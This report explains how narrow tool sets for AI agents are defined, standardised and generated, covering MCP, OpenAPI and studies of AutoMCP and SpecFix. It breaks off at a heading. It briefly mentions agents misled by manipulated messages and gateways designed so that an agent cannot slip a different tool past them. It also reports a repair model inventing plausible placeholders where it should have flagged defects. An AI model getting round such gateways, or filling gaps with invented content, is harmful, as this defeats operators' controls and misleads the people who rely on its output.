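# Shared action standards for AI agents: can narrow tool sets be written once, reused and kept narrow?

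## What is a narrow agent interface, and why does building one cost so much?

An AI agent is a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", as the software developer Willison (2025) defines it in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as one that looks up the weather or sends an email. Each tool has a name, a description and defined inputs. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program runs the tools. The program sends the model the user's request and the list of tools, runs the call that the model writes, and returns the result so that the model can choose its next step.

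Developers can give an agent a few powerful tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it attempt almost anything a person can do at a computer. They can instead limit it to a list of specific actions. The list makes the agent easier to check, but somebody has to design, build and maintain it for every service the agent uses. Common standards might let people do this work once and share it. How much they can share depends on what makes a set of tools narrow and which parts of building one take the most work.

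### An assistant with two powers

Suppose a household wants an assistant that may dim lights and lock doors and do nothing else. Its developer writes two tools. Each needs an action schema, the machine-readable definition of an action: its name, its inputs with their allowed values, and its result. For dimming, it could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "dim_light",
  "description": "Set the brightness of one light, in percent.",
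  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "light": { "enum": ["hall", "kitchen", "bedroom"] },
      "level": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 100 }
    },
    "required": ["light", "level"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "level": { "type": "integer" } }
  }
}
```

The other tool, `lock_door`, takes one input, which must be "front" or "back". With three lights, 101 brightness levels and two doors, the assistant can make 305 different calls. A reader can take them all in at a glance and see that none of them unlocks a door. If the model makes a mistake or a stranger's message misleads it, the worst it can do through these tools is leave the house dark and a resident locked out, provided the code behind them works correctly.

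The same assistant could instead have a command line on the computer that runs the house. This is a single tool, `run_command`, whose only input is a string of text. That string can dim the kitchen light, but it can also unlock the front door, delete the camera recordings, install a program or send the household's documents to someone else. A string of 100 printable characters can take about 10^198 forms, and the effect of a command also depends on what other software is on the machine and what the command fetches from the internet, so nobody can list in advance everything the tool can do.

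### Narrowness is about effects

An agent's action space is everything it can bring about through its tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute survey of public agent tools, defines that space by the agent's tools, separately from how clever or independent the agent is. A narrow interface is a set of tools whose possible effects are few enough to list in advance, regardless of how many tools it contains. A general-purpose tool, such as a browser, a command line or a raw database query, has effects that nobody can list in advance.

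How narrow an interface is depends on what its tools can do, which can't be judged by counting them. If `run_command` accepts only four strings, each of which triggers one fixed routine, it is as narrow as four separate tools. An agent with forty carefully defined tools and one unrestricted database query does not have a narrow interface, because the query alone can do more than the other forty together.

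Judging how narrow a tool is by its inputs alone is nearly as misleading. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. In its specification, *Tools* (2026) describes a `get_weather` tool that takes a location as free text and an `execute_sql` tool that takes a database query as free text. Both schemas allow an unlimited number of different inputs. Any text sent to `get_weather` should produce a weather report or an error, but a query sent to `execute_sql` can read, rewrite or erase whatever the database account allows. The difference lies in the code behind each tool and the permissions of the account it uses, so a reader who sees only the schema cannot always tell how narrow a tool is. A developer can therefore narrow a query tool without changing its schema, by giving it an account that can only read one table.

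Home Assistant, a program for running smart homes, provides a real counterpart to the household example. Its *Model Context Protocol* page describes two built-in sets of tools. "Device control" reads and operates only the devices that the user has exposed to voice assistants. The set called "Home Assistant" can perform any action, but only administrators can use it. The actions in Home Assistant's *List of available actions* range from turning on a light to restarting the system. By default, the main connection offers both sets.

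Narrow and general tools are harder to tell apart in practice than the definition suggests. Stein used a language model to label servers (programs that offer tools to agents) as narrow or general, and six human experts, each checking 100 servers, agreed with its labels 72% of the time, a level that statisticians call fair. The labels also differ slightly from the definition because Stein classed each server as a whole, by the environment it opens up. Access to a platform through its programming interface counted as narrow, and browser or computer use counted as general. A raw query tool for one company's database would probably count as narrow under that scheme, even though it is general when judged by its effects.

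Narrow tools can still do harm. One of Stein's examples of a narrow tool sends cryptocurrency, and a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse. The benefit of narrowness is a list that somebody can read and argue about before the agent runs.

### Where the work goes

The two tools for the household look like an afternoon's programming. Most of the cost sits around the code, in six kinds of work.

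**Choosing the actions.** The developer has to decide exactly what each action permits, such as whether "may dim" includes turning a light up to full brightness or off, and whether the assistant may lock a door while someone is in the garden. The developer also cannot simply copy the functions that a service already offers to programmers. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* calls this a common error. A conventional program can easily page through every contact in an address book, but the full list uses up an agent's limited working memory, so Anthropic recommends a tool that searches contacts over one that lists them.

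**Writing schemas and descriptions.** The model decides when to call a tool based on the tool's description. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* warns that a script needs a good description for the model to find it and use it at the right time. For each tool, Home Assistant also asks developers to declare whether it only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect and whether it reaches outside the home. If they declare nothing, the software defaults to the least safe answer for all four.

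**Writing adapters.** An adapter is the code that turns a standard action into calls that a particular service or device accepts. Lamp makers may use different brightness scales, such as percent or 0 to 254, and some lamps may accept commands over the home network while others accept them only through the maker's cloud account. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) lists custom connecting code, separate login handling and data conversion among the work that each new service usually requires.

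**Testing.** Ordinary tests can show that `dim_light` dims the light, but not whether a model will pick the right tool when someone complains about the glare. Anthropic therefore advises developers to run agents on realistic tasks, some of which need dozens of tool calls, and to read the transcripts. When it tested a web search tool, it found that the model kept adding "2025" to queries needlessly, and it fixed the problem by improving the tool's description. The source of a fault can also be hard to find. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) compared reported faults within the same collection of projects and found that those involving MCP needed more discussion among developers than other faults. Many of the MCP faults crossed the boundaries between server, agent product, tool and the user's machine.

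**Security review.** A short list of actions is quick to read, but a reviewer must still confirm that the code keeps to the list and rejects unauthorized callers. Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes server developers responsible for validating inputs, controlling access, limiting the rate of calls and cleaning up outputs. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that MCP has no mandatory review and that people typically install servers straight from source repositories. In the scan reported in *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), one server in nine exposed functions without asking callers to identify themselves. Serious problems occurred at a rate near 7.6%, and came mostly from software that lets everyone in when a setting is missing, much less from sophisticated attacks.

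Adapters need **upkeep** because the services they connect to change. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, traced the release histories of 515 MCP servers and found that by the latest version developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. They also tested a larger group of hosted servers every week for three months, during which the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. These figures overstate what a well-run company would face, because the servers are public and of very mixed quality, and rewording a description was among the most common changes. But even rewording can affect a model that reads the description. After simulated changes patterned on the real ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 13.7% and 14.4% worse at fulfilling tasks. Added and altered tools caused the decline, while removing redundant ones made almost no difference.

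Careful design reduces upkeep but cannot eliminate it. The review *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) attributes most incompatible changes to maintainers who tidy or redesign their own software. It distinguishes these from changes that other people's software forces on maintainers, which careful design cannot prevent. For someone who writes an adapter, every change a lamp maker makes is of this second kind.

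Neither Anthropic nor Home Assistant reports how many hours any of this work takes, and the proportions surely vary by system. A lamp needs a few actions and a thin adapter, while an accounting system needs months of argument about what an agent may post to the ledger.

### Two hundred connections or forty-five

Suppose each of five agent products should work with each of forty services. If developers build each connection separately, they build 5 × 40 = 200 integrations. With a common standard, each product and each service implements the standard once, which makes 5 + 40 = 45 implementations. In general, M products and N services need M × N integrations without a standard and M + N implementations with one.

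A shared standard saves more work as the number of products and services grows. Without one, adding a forty-first service takes five more integrations and adding a sixth product takes forty, whereas with a standard each addition takes one implementation. For 20 agent frameworks and 50 tool providers, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a total of 1,000 connectors without a standard and 70 implementations with one. Supporting M programming languages in N code editors likewise took M × N integrations until Microsoft specified a common protocol between the two, as Visual Studio Code's *Language Server Extension Guide* recounts. Anthropic gave much the same reason for MCP when it released the protocol in November 2024, saying that every new data source needed its own custom implementation.

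The arithmetic is correct, but it overstates the standard's advantage in several ways. First, 200 is a maximum. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) says only that the old burden "conceptually approached" M × N. If each of the five products connected to only eight services, they would need 40 separate integrations, fewer than the 45 implementations needed for every product and service to support the standard.

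The count also leaves out the work on the standard itself. People have to draft and negotiate it, write software libraries and tests for it, and revise it, and a revision can require new work in all 45 places.

A common standard reduces the differences among products but doesn't remove them. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) reports that LibreChat, a chat program, rejected an MCP tool's description of more than 1,200 characters as too long. Home Assistant gives separate connection instructions for Claude, ChatGPT, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, although all five support the protocol. Some of the work that the formula counts as one implementation must still be done separately for each pair of products, though far less of it than before.

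The largest omission is the work each service requires. The formula counts each of the forty services as one unit, but somebody still has to choose its actions, write the schemas and descriptions, and build, test, review and maintain the adapter. A common connection lets them do this once instead of separately for each of the five agent products, but whoever builds the next service still has to start again.

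### Shared plumbing and shared actions

Standards differ in how much of that remaining work they cover. A description format standardizes how people write actions down and how programs call them, but not what the actions are. OpenAPI, which describes web services, and MCP are both description formats. An action vocabulary defines the actions themselves and their meaning, so developers can share the design of the actions. The smart-home standard Matter does this with its commands for devices.

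Suppose that ten of the forty services are brands of lamp. With only a description format, each brand's author designs a different tool for dimming. One calls it `dim_light` and sets brightness in percent, another calls it `set_level` and uses a scale that goes up to 254, and a third includes brightness in a general `update_device` tool that can also reset the lamp. All ten tools can follow the format. An action vocabulary would give the brands a single dimming command with one range and one meaning, but each brand would still need its own adapter to carry it out.

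The difference matters when the household writes its rules. If "may dim lights" refers to a command that every lamp shares, the rule still works when the household buys a new brand. If it refers to a tool by name, somebody has to find the new brand's equivalent and check what else that tool can do. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* does not address this problem. In its example, a customer support agent moves from Salesforce to HubSpot, two rival systems for customer records, by swapping one MCP server for another while its safety constraints stay the same. The connection could plausibly be switched this way, but a constraint that names permitted tools can stay the same only if both servers happen to offer tools with the same names, inputs and effects, which MCP does not require.

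| Kind of work | What a description format shares | What an action vocabulary shares |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the actions | Nothing | The choice, for all services of one kind |
| Schemas and descriptions | The notation | Names, inputs, allowed values and meaning |
| Adapters | The side facing the agent product | A fixed target; each service still needs its own |
| Testing | Checks that messages are well formed | Checks that each action has its defined effect |
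| Security review | Common rules for connection and login | Review of the action list, but not of each adapter |
| Upkeep | The connecting code | A stable definition, behind which adapters can change |

The right-hand column assumes that the brands have agreed on a vocabulary. To do so, ten lamp makers must settle what dimming means, and the common command excludes any feature that only one lamp has. A description format needs no such agreement, so it can be used for weather reports, ledgers and databases. Developers can also combine the two by publishing the common dimming command as a tool that any MCP product can call. The five agent products then share one way of connecting and the ten brands share one definition of dimming, but each brand's engineers still have to write an adapter.

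## What do OpenAPI and MCP standardise, and what do they leave to each author?

GitHub, where programmers store and share code, lets other software search its projects, or repositories. It describes this search both in OpenAPI for programmers and as an MCP tool for agents. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2026) prints the two descriptions side by side. The action is nearly the same in both, so comparing them shows what each format standardises.

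### One search in OpenAPI

An OpenAPI document lists the operations of a web service, meaning the kinds of request that other software can send it. The entry for repository search, slightly shortened, looks like this:

```yaml
paths:
  /search/repositories:
    get:
      parameters:
        - name: q
          in: query
          required: true
          schema: { type: string }
        - name: sort
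          in: query
          required: false
          schema:
            type: string
            enum: [stars, forks, help-wanted-issues, updated]
        - name: order
          in: query
          schema:
            type: string
            enum: [desc, asc]
      security:
        - token: []
components:
  securitySchemes:
    token: { type: http, scheme: bearer }
```

The lines about `token` are a typical login rule, not GitHub's own. The rest comes from GitHub.

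The path, `/search/repositories`, is the operation's address within the service. The method, `get`, is the type of web request. By the general rules of the web, a GET request should only read data, while other methods, such as POST and DELETE, can change it. Of the operation's three parameters, the caller must supply `q`, the text to search for, and may choose one of four values for `sort` and one of two for `order`. The security scheme requires the caller to send a token, a secret string that identifies an account.

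To find chess projects, most popular first, a program therefore sends `GET /search/repositories?q=chess&sort=stars&order=desc` along with its token. Because the document is machine-readable, tools such as Swagger Codegen and OpenAPI Generator can turn it into code for calling the service. A program can also use the document to reject an invalid value such as `sort=colour` before sending anything.

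### The same search in MCP

On GitHub's MCP server the search becomes a tool:

```json
{
  "name": "search_repositories",
  "description": "Find GitHub repositories by name, description, or topics.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "query": { "type": "string" },
      "sort": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["stars", "forks", "help-wanted-issues", "updated"]
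      },
      "order": { "type": "string", "enum": ["asc", "desc"] }
    },
    "required": ["query"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

An agent product gets this definition by sending the server a `tools/list` message, and the server answers with every tool it offers. If a user then asks for popular chess programs and the model chooses this tool, the product sends the server a `tools/call` message:

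```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_repositories",
    "arguments": { "query": "chess", "sort": "stars" }
  }
}
```

A real request also carries the protocol version and some details about the agent product. The server passes the search to GitHub's ordinary web service and returns the answer. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, the server reports a faulty request. If the tool runs but fails, under the Model Context Protocol specification the server marks the result as an error and explains what went wrong, so that the model can correct the inputs and try again.

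The OpenAPI and MCP versions allow the same values for `sort`. The MCP version leaves out the path and method, and login is handled in the connection to the server instead of in the definition of the action. `q` is renamed `query`, presumably because a word is clearer to a model than a letter. Instead of the rule that a GET request only reads data, MCP has an optional hint that a tool is read-only, which agent products must not trust unless they trust the server. The written description matters more in MCP because the model relies on it each time it chooses a tool, whereas a programmer using OpenAPI reads it once and then writes code.

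Every MCP call has the same form, whether the server searches GitHub, opens a file on a laptop or dims a lamp, so an agent product can implement the protocol once. OpenAPI covers only web services, and each operation has its own path, method and placement of inputs.

The agent also receives the list of tools while it is running, and a server may shorten that list according to the caller's permissions. A read-only account, for example, could receive a list with no write tools. The specification doesn't require this filtering, so an agent with a restricted account may still see tools it cannot use.

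### From Swagger to the Linux Foundation

OpenAPI began as Swagger, a format that Tony Tam devised at the online dictionary company Wordnik in the early 2010s to document its web service. The software company SmartBear later took over Swagger and in 2015 gave the specification to the OpenAPI Initiative, a new group under the Linux Foundation. The group renamed the specification OpenAPI.

OpenAI connected the OpenAPI format to language models in March 2023 with ChatGPT plugins. A company published an OpenAPI document and a short file describing the plugin, and the model chose which operations to call. OpenAI shut down plugins a year later, after adding the same method to custom versions of ChatGPT.

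When Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, the specification defined a tool by its name, description and input schema, and every revision since has kept all three. At the end of 2025 Anthropic donated the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. That foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, which also hosts OpenAPI, so both formats are now under neutral governance.

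A group of Core Maintainers decides which proposals enter the MCP specification. A standards-track proposal also needs a matching test in a shared test suite before it becomes final. The tests check whether software follows the protocol, but nothing in the process checks whether two servers that do the same job offer the same tools.

### The revision of July 2026

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts the version dated 28 July 2026 as MCP's fifth. This version's largest change is the removal of sessions. Busy services run several copies of the same server, and an agent product previously opened a session with one copy and had to send every later call to that copy. Under Model Context Protocol (2026), each request carries the details that the session used to hold, so any copy can answer it. The maintainers call this a "stateless" core.

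Authors have to rewrite tools that relied on sessions. For example, if a shop's server must remember a customer's basket, one tool now creates the basket and returns an identifier, which the model includes whenever it adds an item. The maintainers say this works better than a hidden session because the identifier is visible to the model, which can use it across tools. But the model could also supply another customer's identifier, by mistake or because it was manipulated. The specification therefore advises servers to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the basket.

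Requests sent over the web must now also include the tool's name in their headers, so a company can place a gateway between the agent and the server that blocks particular tools by name without parsing the message body. According to the Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate, servers reject a request if its header and body don't match, so an agent cannot get past the gateway by naming a harmless tool in the header and a different one in the body.

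A server can still pause a call to ask the user a question, but it no longer needs to hold a connection open. It returns the question, such as "Delete 3 files?" in the release-candidate post, and the agent product repeats the call with the answer attached. The database company Supabase welcomed the change because it wants users to confirm queries that would delete data, and its server keeps no sessions.

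Tool authors can also write more exact schemas. The revision opens tool definitions to all of JSON Schema 2020-12, the notation in which MCP describes inputs and results. Authors can now combine alternatives, set conditions and reuse definitions. A lamp tool could accept either a brightness or a named scene, but never both:

```json
"oneOf": [
  { "required": ["level"] },
  { "required": ["scene"] }
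]
```

This helps authors write narrow tools, because the schema can exclude combinations that once needed a check in the code or a warning in the description. It doesn't require them to do so, and a tool that takes any text and runs it as a command is still valid.

New features can now be added to MCP as extensions, which are optional for servers and agent products and have their own version numbers. The official extensions cover interactive panels inside a conversation, long-running tasks and centrally managed logins for companies. None defines an action such as creating an appointment.

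The revision broke existing software, and the maintainers say they don't intend that to be the norm. Under a new policy, they must wait at least twelve months between marking a feature as outdated and removing it. The policy covers features of the protocol but not the tools built on it. A server's list of tools may change over time, so GitHub could rename `search_repositories` tomorrow and still conform. Liu and colleagues traced release histories in which developers altered or withdrew many tools, and those changes would have broken no rule of this kind.

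No newer version had come out by mid-November 2026. On 11 November, the Model Context Protocol blog announced a release every six months, with the next due on 30 March 2027. The protocol's August roadmap includes plans for a clearer contract for results and a way for servers to reveal long lists of tools gradually.

A draft extension published on 10 November would standardise how a file reaches a tool, but each author would still choose the tool's name and what it does with the file. An author could mark an input as a file and set the permitted types and maximum size. The agent product would then upload the file without passing its contents through the model. The draft's example is a tool called `save_to_folder`. Another storage company could use the same extension for a tool called `upload_document` that replaces any older file of the same name.

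### Two calendars, no shared action

Suppose one company builds an MCP server for an office calendar and another builds one for a family calendar. Both follow the specification exactly.

| What the user wants | Office calendar | Family calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Add an appointment | `create_event` | `schedule_meeting` |
| Say how long it lasts | A start time and an end time | A start time and a number of minutes |
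| Invite guests | `create_event` emails them at once | A separate tool, `send_invites`, emails them |
| Cancel one date of a weekly meeting | `delete_event` removes that date | `delete_event` removes the whole series |

An agent that can use one calendar can connect to the other without new connecting code, but the two calendars have no action in common. The most awkward case is the last row, where two actions with the same name have different effects. OpenAPI would not help, because both companies could describe these operations in it and keep the same differences.

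MCP's rules for tool names mostly cover format. A name should have between 1 and 128 characters and contain only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. The specification lists `getUser`, `DATA_EXPORT_v2` and `admin.tools.list` as valid examples, which follow three different naming conventions. Names should be unique within one server, but two servers may each have a tool called `search`, in which case the specification suggests adding a prefix that identifies the server.

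Each author also decides which actions to include. GitHub's web service has more than 600 operations, and Mastouri and colleagues counted 51 tools on its MCP server. Slack, a workplace messaging service, has more than 200 methods, while the Slack server they looked at has eight tools. These may be sensible selections, but two messaging servers could each have eight tools and let an agent do quite different things.

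### What 1,470 servers have in common

Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* reports a 2025 survey of how server authors used this freedom. The researchers sampled servers from Smithery, a registry with more than 7,000 entries, and hand-picked popular ones from Docker's registry. They removed duplicates and servers that were empty or failed to launch, which left 1,470. A program then recorded every tool and used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to plan test calls meant to use each tool at least once.

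Most servers had four tools or fewer. The largest had 256, and each of the next ten had more than 100. Microsoft counted 91 tools on GitHub's server, while Mastouri and colleagues found 51, so counts for the same server can vary considerably.

Microsoft found name collisions among 775 tools, about 6% of the 12,643 whose inputs the survey recorded. The most common name was `search`, which appeared on 32 servers. Collisions are a modest nuisance for an agent product, which can add prefixes, as Claude Code does, or refuse to continue, as OpenAI's Agents SDK does. The low rate also means that authors rarely chose the same name.

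The rarity of shared tool names is weak evidence by itself, because a weather server and a payroll server have no reason to share tools. Web search is a fairer test, since many servers do roughly the same job. Microsoft lists more than twenty names for web search and closely related tools, including `websearch`, `search-web`, `web_search`, `search_web`, `google_search` and `search_google`. Some of the others search only news, images or scholarly papers, so the list covers more than one action. But even for plain web search, the protocol doesn't set a common name, inputs or results.

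The ten most common shared names include `execute_query`, with 11 instances, and `execute_command`, with eight. Both sound like general-purpose tools rather than narrow ones, though the survey did not cover what they do.

Results varied even more than names. Microsoft measured their length in tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes, which are usually short words or parts of longer ones. Across the 1,312 tools that the program called successfully, the median result was 98 tokens, while the tool with the longest results averaged 557,766, more than GPT-5 could process at once. MCP fixes how a server packages a result but gives no guidance on its length. Two search tools with identical names and inputs could differ greatly in use if one returns ten titles and the other returns ten complete web pages.

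Authors also didn't always follow what MCP does define, such as how to mark a result as an error. GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of the 5,983 results that servers had not marked as errors described an error. Missing logins probably explain some of these failures, since Microsoft's program had no accounts for many services, but they don't explain why the servers left the error mark off.

The survey is more than a year old and covers public servers of uneven quality, so its exact figures have surely changed, but the gap it exposed remains. Microsoft asked the maintainers to add formal namespaces, and the specification still only recommends prefixes. Namespaces would let an agent product distinguish two tools called `delete_event` from different servers, but they would not create common actions, because each tool would still do whatever its author decided.

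### Can the model work it out?

Language models depend less on common names than ordinary software does. A conventional program written to call `create_event` fails if the tool is named `schedule_meeting` instead. A model can read both descriptions, recognise that each tool adds an appointment, and supply an end time or a number of minutes as needed. MCP relies on this ability, since it lets the model find and choose tools from the context of a conversation. The same ability probably explains why MCP spread so fast. The automation company Zapier alone offers 30,000 tools across 7,000 services, and most of those services have no industry body that could have agreed on a list of actions first.

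The argument holds only if the description contains what the model needs, and many descriptions don't. Mastouri and colleagues cite a study by Hasan and colleagues of 856 MCP tools, in which 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one "smell", a programmers' term for a sign of poor quality that may or may not cause a failure. That figure doesn't show how many descriptions are harmful rather than merely untidy. More worryingly, 56% did not state the tool's purpose clearly. If the description of `delete_event` does not mention repeating meetings, a model or a person has to guess what will happen to them.

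A model can repair some of this. Microsoft reports that Anthropic had an agent test defective tools and rewrite their descriptions, which cut task completion time by 40%. An agent that tries `delete_event` on a test calendar could discover that the tool removes the whole series and add a warning. This supports relying on models, although somebody has to run the tests for every server and repeat them when a tool changes.

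Models also have trouble with deeply nested inputs. Microsoft found one tool with inputs nested 20 levels deep, and it cites a finding by Composio, a supplier of MCP servers, that flattening inputs improved tool calling by 47%. The richer schemas that MCP has allowed since July 2026 could therefore make a tool narrower but harder for a model to use.

The same description also has to serve every model. Microsoft points to OpenAI's advice that examples in a description can prevent recurring mistakes but may make reasoning models perform worse. An MCP server's author cannot know which model will read its tools, so cannot tailor the description to each one. Neither Microsoft nor Mastouri and colleagues tested the same agent with shared and unshared names, and it is still unknown how much a common vocabulary would help a model choose correctly.

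A model that read every schema perfectly would solve the problem of calling tools, but rules that name tools, like the household's rule for its lamps, would still have to be checked for each service. A gateway that blocks `delete_event` lets `remove_meeting` through. A rule against deleting a whole series of meetings has to block `delete_event` on the family calendar but allow it on the office calendar. A company could have a language model sort each new tool under the right rule, but the limit on the agent would depend on the kind of judgement about which Stein's experts and model disagreed more than a quarter of the time.

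## How much of a narrow tool set can be generated from an existing API description?

Many companies have already described their web services in OpenAPI. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* cites a collection of 1,275,568 valid OpenAPI documents gathered from public sources by January 2024, and puts the number of operations in Alibaba Cloud alone at between 10,000 and 100,000. As the two versions of GitHub's repository search show, an OpenAPI document contains much of what an MCP tool needs, so a program could translate one format into the other and spare developers from writing tools by hand.

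A program that reads an API description can generate nearly all the code that calls the service. But the tools it produces let an agent do everything in the description, so a designer still has to choose the few operations the agent should have.

*Making REST APIs Agent-Ready* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Kessentini, 2025) tested a generator called AutoMCP on 50 services. REST is the usual style of web service, in which a program sends requests to addresses. In 2026 Mastouri and colleagues enlarged the study and renamed it *From REST to MCP*. It now uses three overlapping collections. The first contains 116 official MCP servers from Anthropic's July 2025 catalogue, each with a publicly documented service and at least ten GitHub stars. The second pairs 42 servers with their companies' OpenAPI documents, to show which of 6,966 operations the official developers kept. The third contains 77 services,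 with 8,890 operations, on which the researchers tested the generator.

Of the 114 official servers whose tools could be listed, 87 ran every tool through the company's REST service and 14 ran some of them that way. The other 13 used other routes, such as direct database connections, which an OpenAPI document does not describe.

### From document to server

AutoMCP is a compiler, a program that translates one formal description into another. It works in five steps:

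1. It reads the OpenAPI document, detects which version of the format the document uses, and works out the service's base address.
2. It resolves references. An OpenAPI document often defines an object once and points to that definition from many places, so AutoMCP copies the definition into each of them. It also repairs small inconsistencies, such as two operations with the same name.
3. It reads the declared login methods and writes a settings file with blanks for the keys or tokens. If the service uses OAuth, in which a user approves access on the service's own page, AutoMCP also generates a small program that handles the approval and stores the resulting token.
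4. It turns each operation into one tool, with an input schema and a function that sends the request.
5. It saves the finished server, which runs as soon as somebody fills in the settings file.

For GitHub's repository search, the fourth step would produce something like this:

```python
@mcp.tool(description="Search repositories")
def search_repos(q: str, sort: str = None, order: str = None):
    headers = {"Authorization": "Bearer " + os.environ["GITHUB_TOKEN"]}
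    reply = requests.get(
        BASE_URL + "/search/repositories",
        params={"q": q, "sort": sort, "order": order},
        headers=headers,
    )
    return reply.json()
```

The function adds the stored token, sends the request and returns the reply. Unlike GitHub's own tool, it keeps the parameter name `q`. A function that deletes a repository would look almost the same, with a different method and path.

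### Three calls in four

The researchers made 2,190 test calls across the 77 services. According to the 2025 version, they tried every operation of the small services and a varied sample from the larger ones, leaving out any that needed a paid subscription or a login restricted to certain countries. They told Claude which tool to use and gave it valid inputs, for instance asking it to create a board with a given name. A call succeeded only if the tool loaded, the service accepted the request and the expected change took place, which in the board example they checked by listing the boards afterwards. This tests the generated code thoroughly, but not whether a model would pick the right tool without being told.

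On the first attempt, 1,666 calls (76%) succeeded. Every call worked for 59 of the 77 services, and no calls worked for 15 of the other 18. Mastouri and colleagues traced the failures to five kinds of defect, all in the OpenAPI documents rather than the generator.

| Defect in the document | Example | Services affected |
|---|---|---|
| Login method missing or wrong | Apaleo's document left out the address where a program obtains its token | 8 |
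| Incomplete service address | ADP's document had an unfilled placeholder instead of an address | 7 |
| Required header or token prefix not mentioned | Notion requires a version header that its document omitted | 5 |
| Wrong type of input | GitLab's document asked for a whole number where the service expected text | 1 |
| Operation wrongly marked as public | Notion's document said that fetching a page needed no login | 2 |

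Some services had more than one defect. Missing or wrong login methods affected about four fifths of the failed calls, far more than any other defect. GitHub's document contained no login declaration, which GitHub lists as a known limitation. The generated tools therefore sent no token, and all 81 test calls failed. In the 2025 version, a 23-line patch restored the declaration, and all 81 calls worked. The document from Stripe, a payments company, had the same kind of defect, and all 151 of its calls failed. These two documents account for 232 of the 524 failures.

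The 76% therefore depends heavily on which services were sampled and how many calls each received. Another large service with the same omission would have lowered it noticeably, even though the fix takes only a few lines. The omission is also common. Mastouri and colleagues cite an analysis by Muñoz Hurtado, Serbout and Pautasso, which found that 62% of more than 900,000 OpenAPI documents had no security documentation. Some of those presumably describe services that need no login, so fewer than 62% would break a generator.

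Documents can also describe operations that do not work yet. Agentverse, a hosting platform for agents, documented about 204 operations in early 2026. According to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), 29 worked with an ordinary token, another 15 needed special login steps or inputs, and many others returned a "not found" error. The platform was young and changing fast, so an established company's document is probably more accurate. But a generator would make a tool for every entry, and an agent would find out which ones fail by calling them.

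### Repairing the documents

In the 2025 version, the researchers corrected 174 lines across nine documents by hand, which raised the number of successful calls from 783 to 1,022 out of 1,023. For the larger study they built SpecFix, which uses a language model to compare an OpenAPI document with the company's written documentation and correct the first three kinds of defect. SpecFix records each change so that a person can review it.

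SpecFix found 19 of the 20 defects it was designed to find and raised one false alarm. After its repairs, 2,063 of the 2,190 calls (94.2%) succeeded, and the number of services on which every call worked rose from 59 to 67. The study's results by service add up to 2,054 successful calls, which would make the rate 93.8%, but the difference is too small to affect the argument.

Three of the 19 repairs were wrong. The documentation for Milvus and VictoriaMetrics, two database products, contained no usable address, so the model invented a placeholder. For Red Hat Insights, the model replaced an unusual identity header with a standard token that the service did not accept. In all three cases, the model should have left the defect for a person instead of writing something plausible.

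The repairs also broke ten previously working calls on three services. SpecFix had added login requirements to operations that were open to everyone or needed a login only in some cases.

All of these errors are easy to notice because the call fails. A wrong or missing statement about what an operation does would be harder to catch. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) points out that the model never sees the code behind a tool. If the description copied from the OpenAPI document does not mention that a deletion is permanent, the tool will run without error and the model will lack the warning. SpecFix does not check for such omissions.

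### Eleven hundred tools for GitHub

GitHub's API description yields 1,114 working tools once its login declaration is repaired. These include tools for every deletion and every change of access rights that the description contains.

The 2025 version of the study treats this breadth as a strength. It reports that AutoMCP's generated servers matched or exceeded the coverage of 14 of the 17 servers that companies had written themselves. It counted 73 tools in GitHub's own server, against 1,038 in the one generated from the document as it then stood. The figures were 11 and 183 for Sentry, which tracks software errors, and 13 and 132 for the database Redis. The generated server is clearly better for a developer who wants access to everything, but someone who wants a list that a person can read before the agent runs would prefer Sentry's 11 tools. Generation doesn't always mean less code, either.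 The generated GitHub server had 46,135 lines, more than four times as many as the official one.

Official developers usually leave out most of an API's operations. Among the 42 paired servers, the median server offered 19% of the operations in its company's API description. The median was 68% for services with at most 25 operations and 6% for those with more than 300. Only five servers offered every operation.

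Official developers omitted some kinds of operation more than others. On average they left out 62% of the operations that only read data, 72% of those that change it and 80% of destructive ones such as deletions. Omission rates were highest for operations that control access, at 94% for authentication (logins and credentials) and 95% for authorization (roles and permissions). They were almost as high for settings and user management, and lowest for analytics, at 59%.

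Mastouri and colleagues conclude that the developers chose deliberately. The differences are too regular to be chance, but the researchers inferred the choices from the finished servers and did not ask the developers about their reasons. Some developers may have favoured read operations because users asked for them, without thinking much about safety. The official selections were also not always cautious. Across all the paired servers, agents could use about 57 of 867 destructive operations.

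Selection matters more because the servers do little else to limit what an agent can do. Of the 87 servers that rely entirely on REST services, 80 (92%) only pass calls through, so a tool on one of them can do whatever the underlying operation can do for the account in use. The other seven add some logic. BrightData's server, for example, fetches a web page and uses a language model to turn it into structured data. Three of the seven add controls, such as limiting the rate of calls or removing suspicious content from replies.

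### Could a program make the selection?

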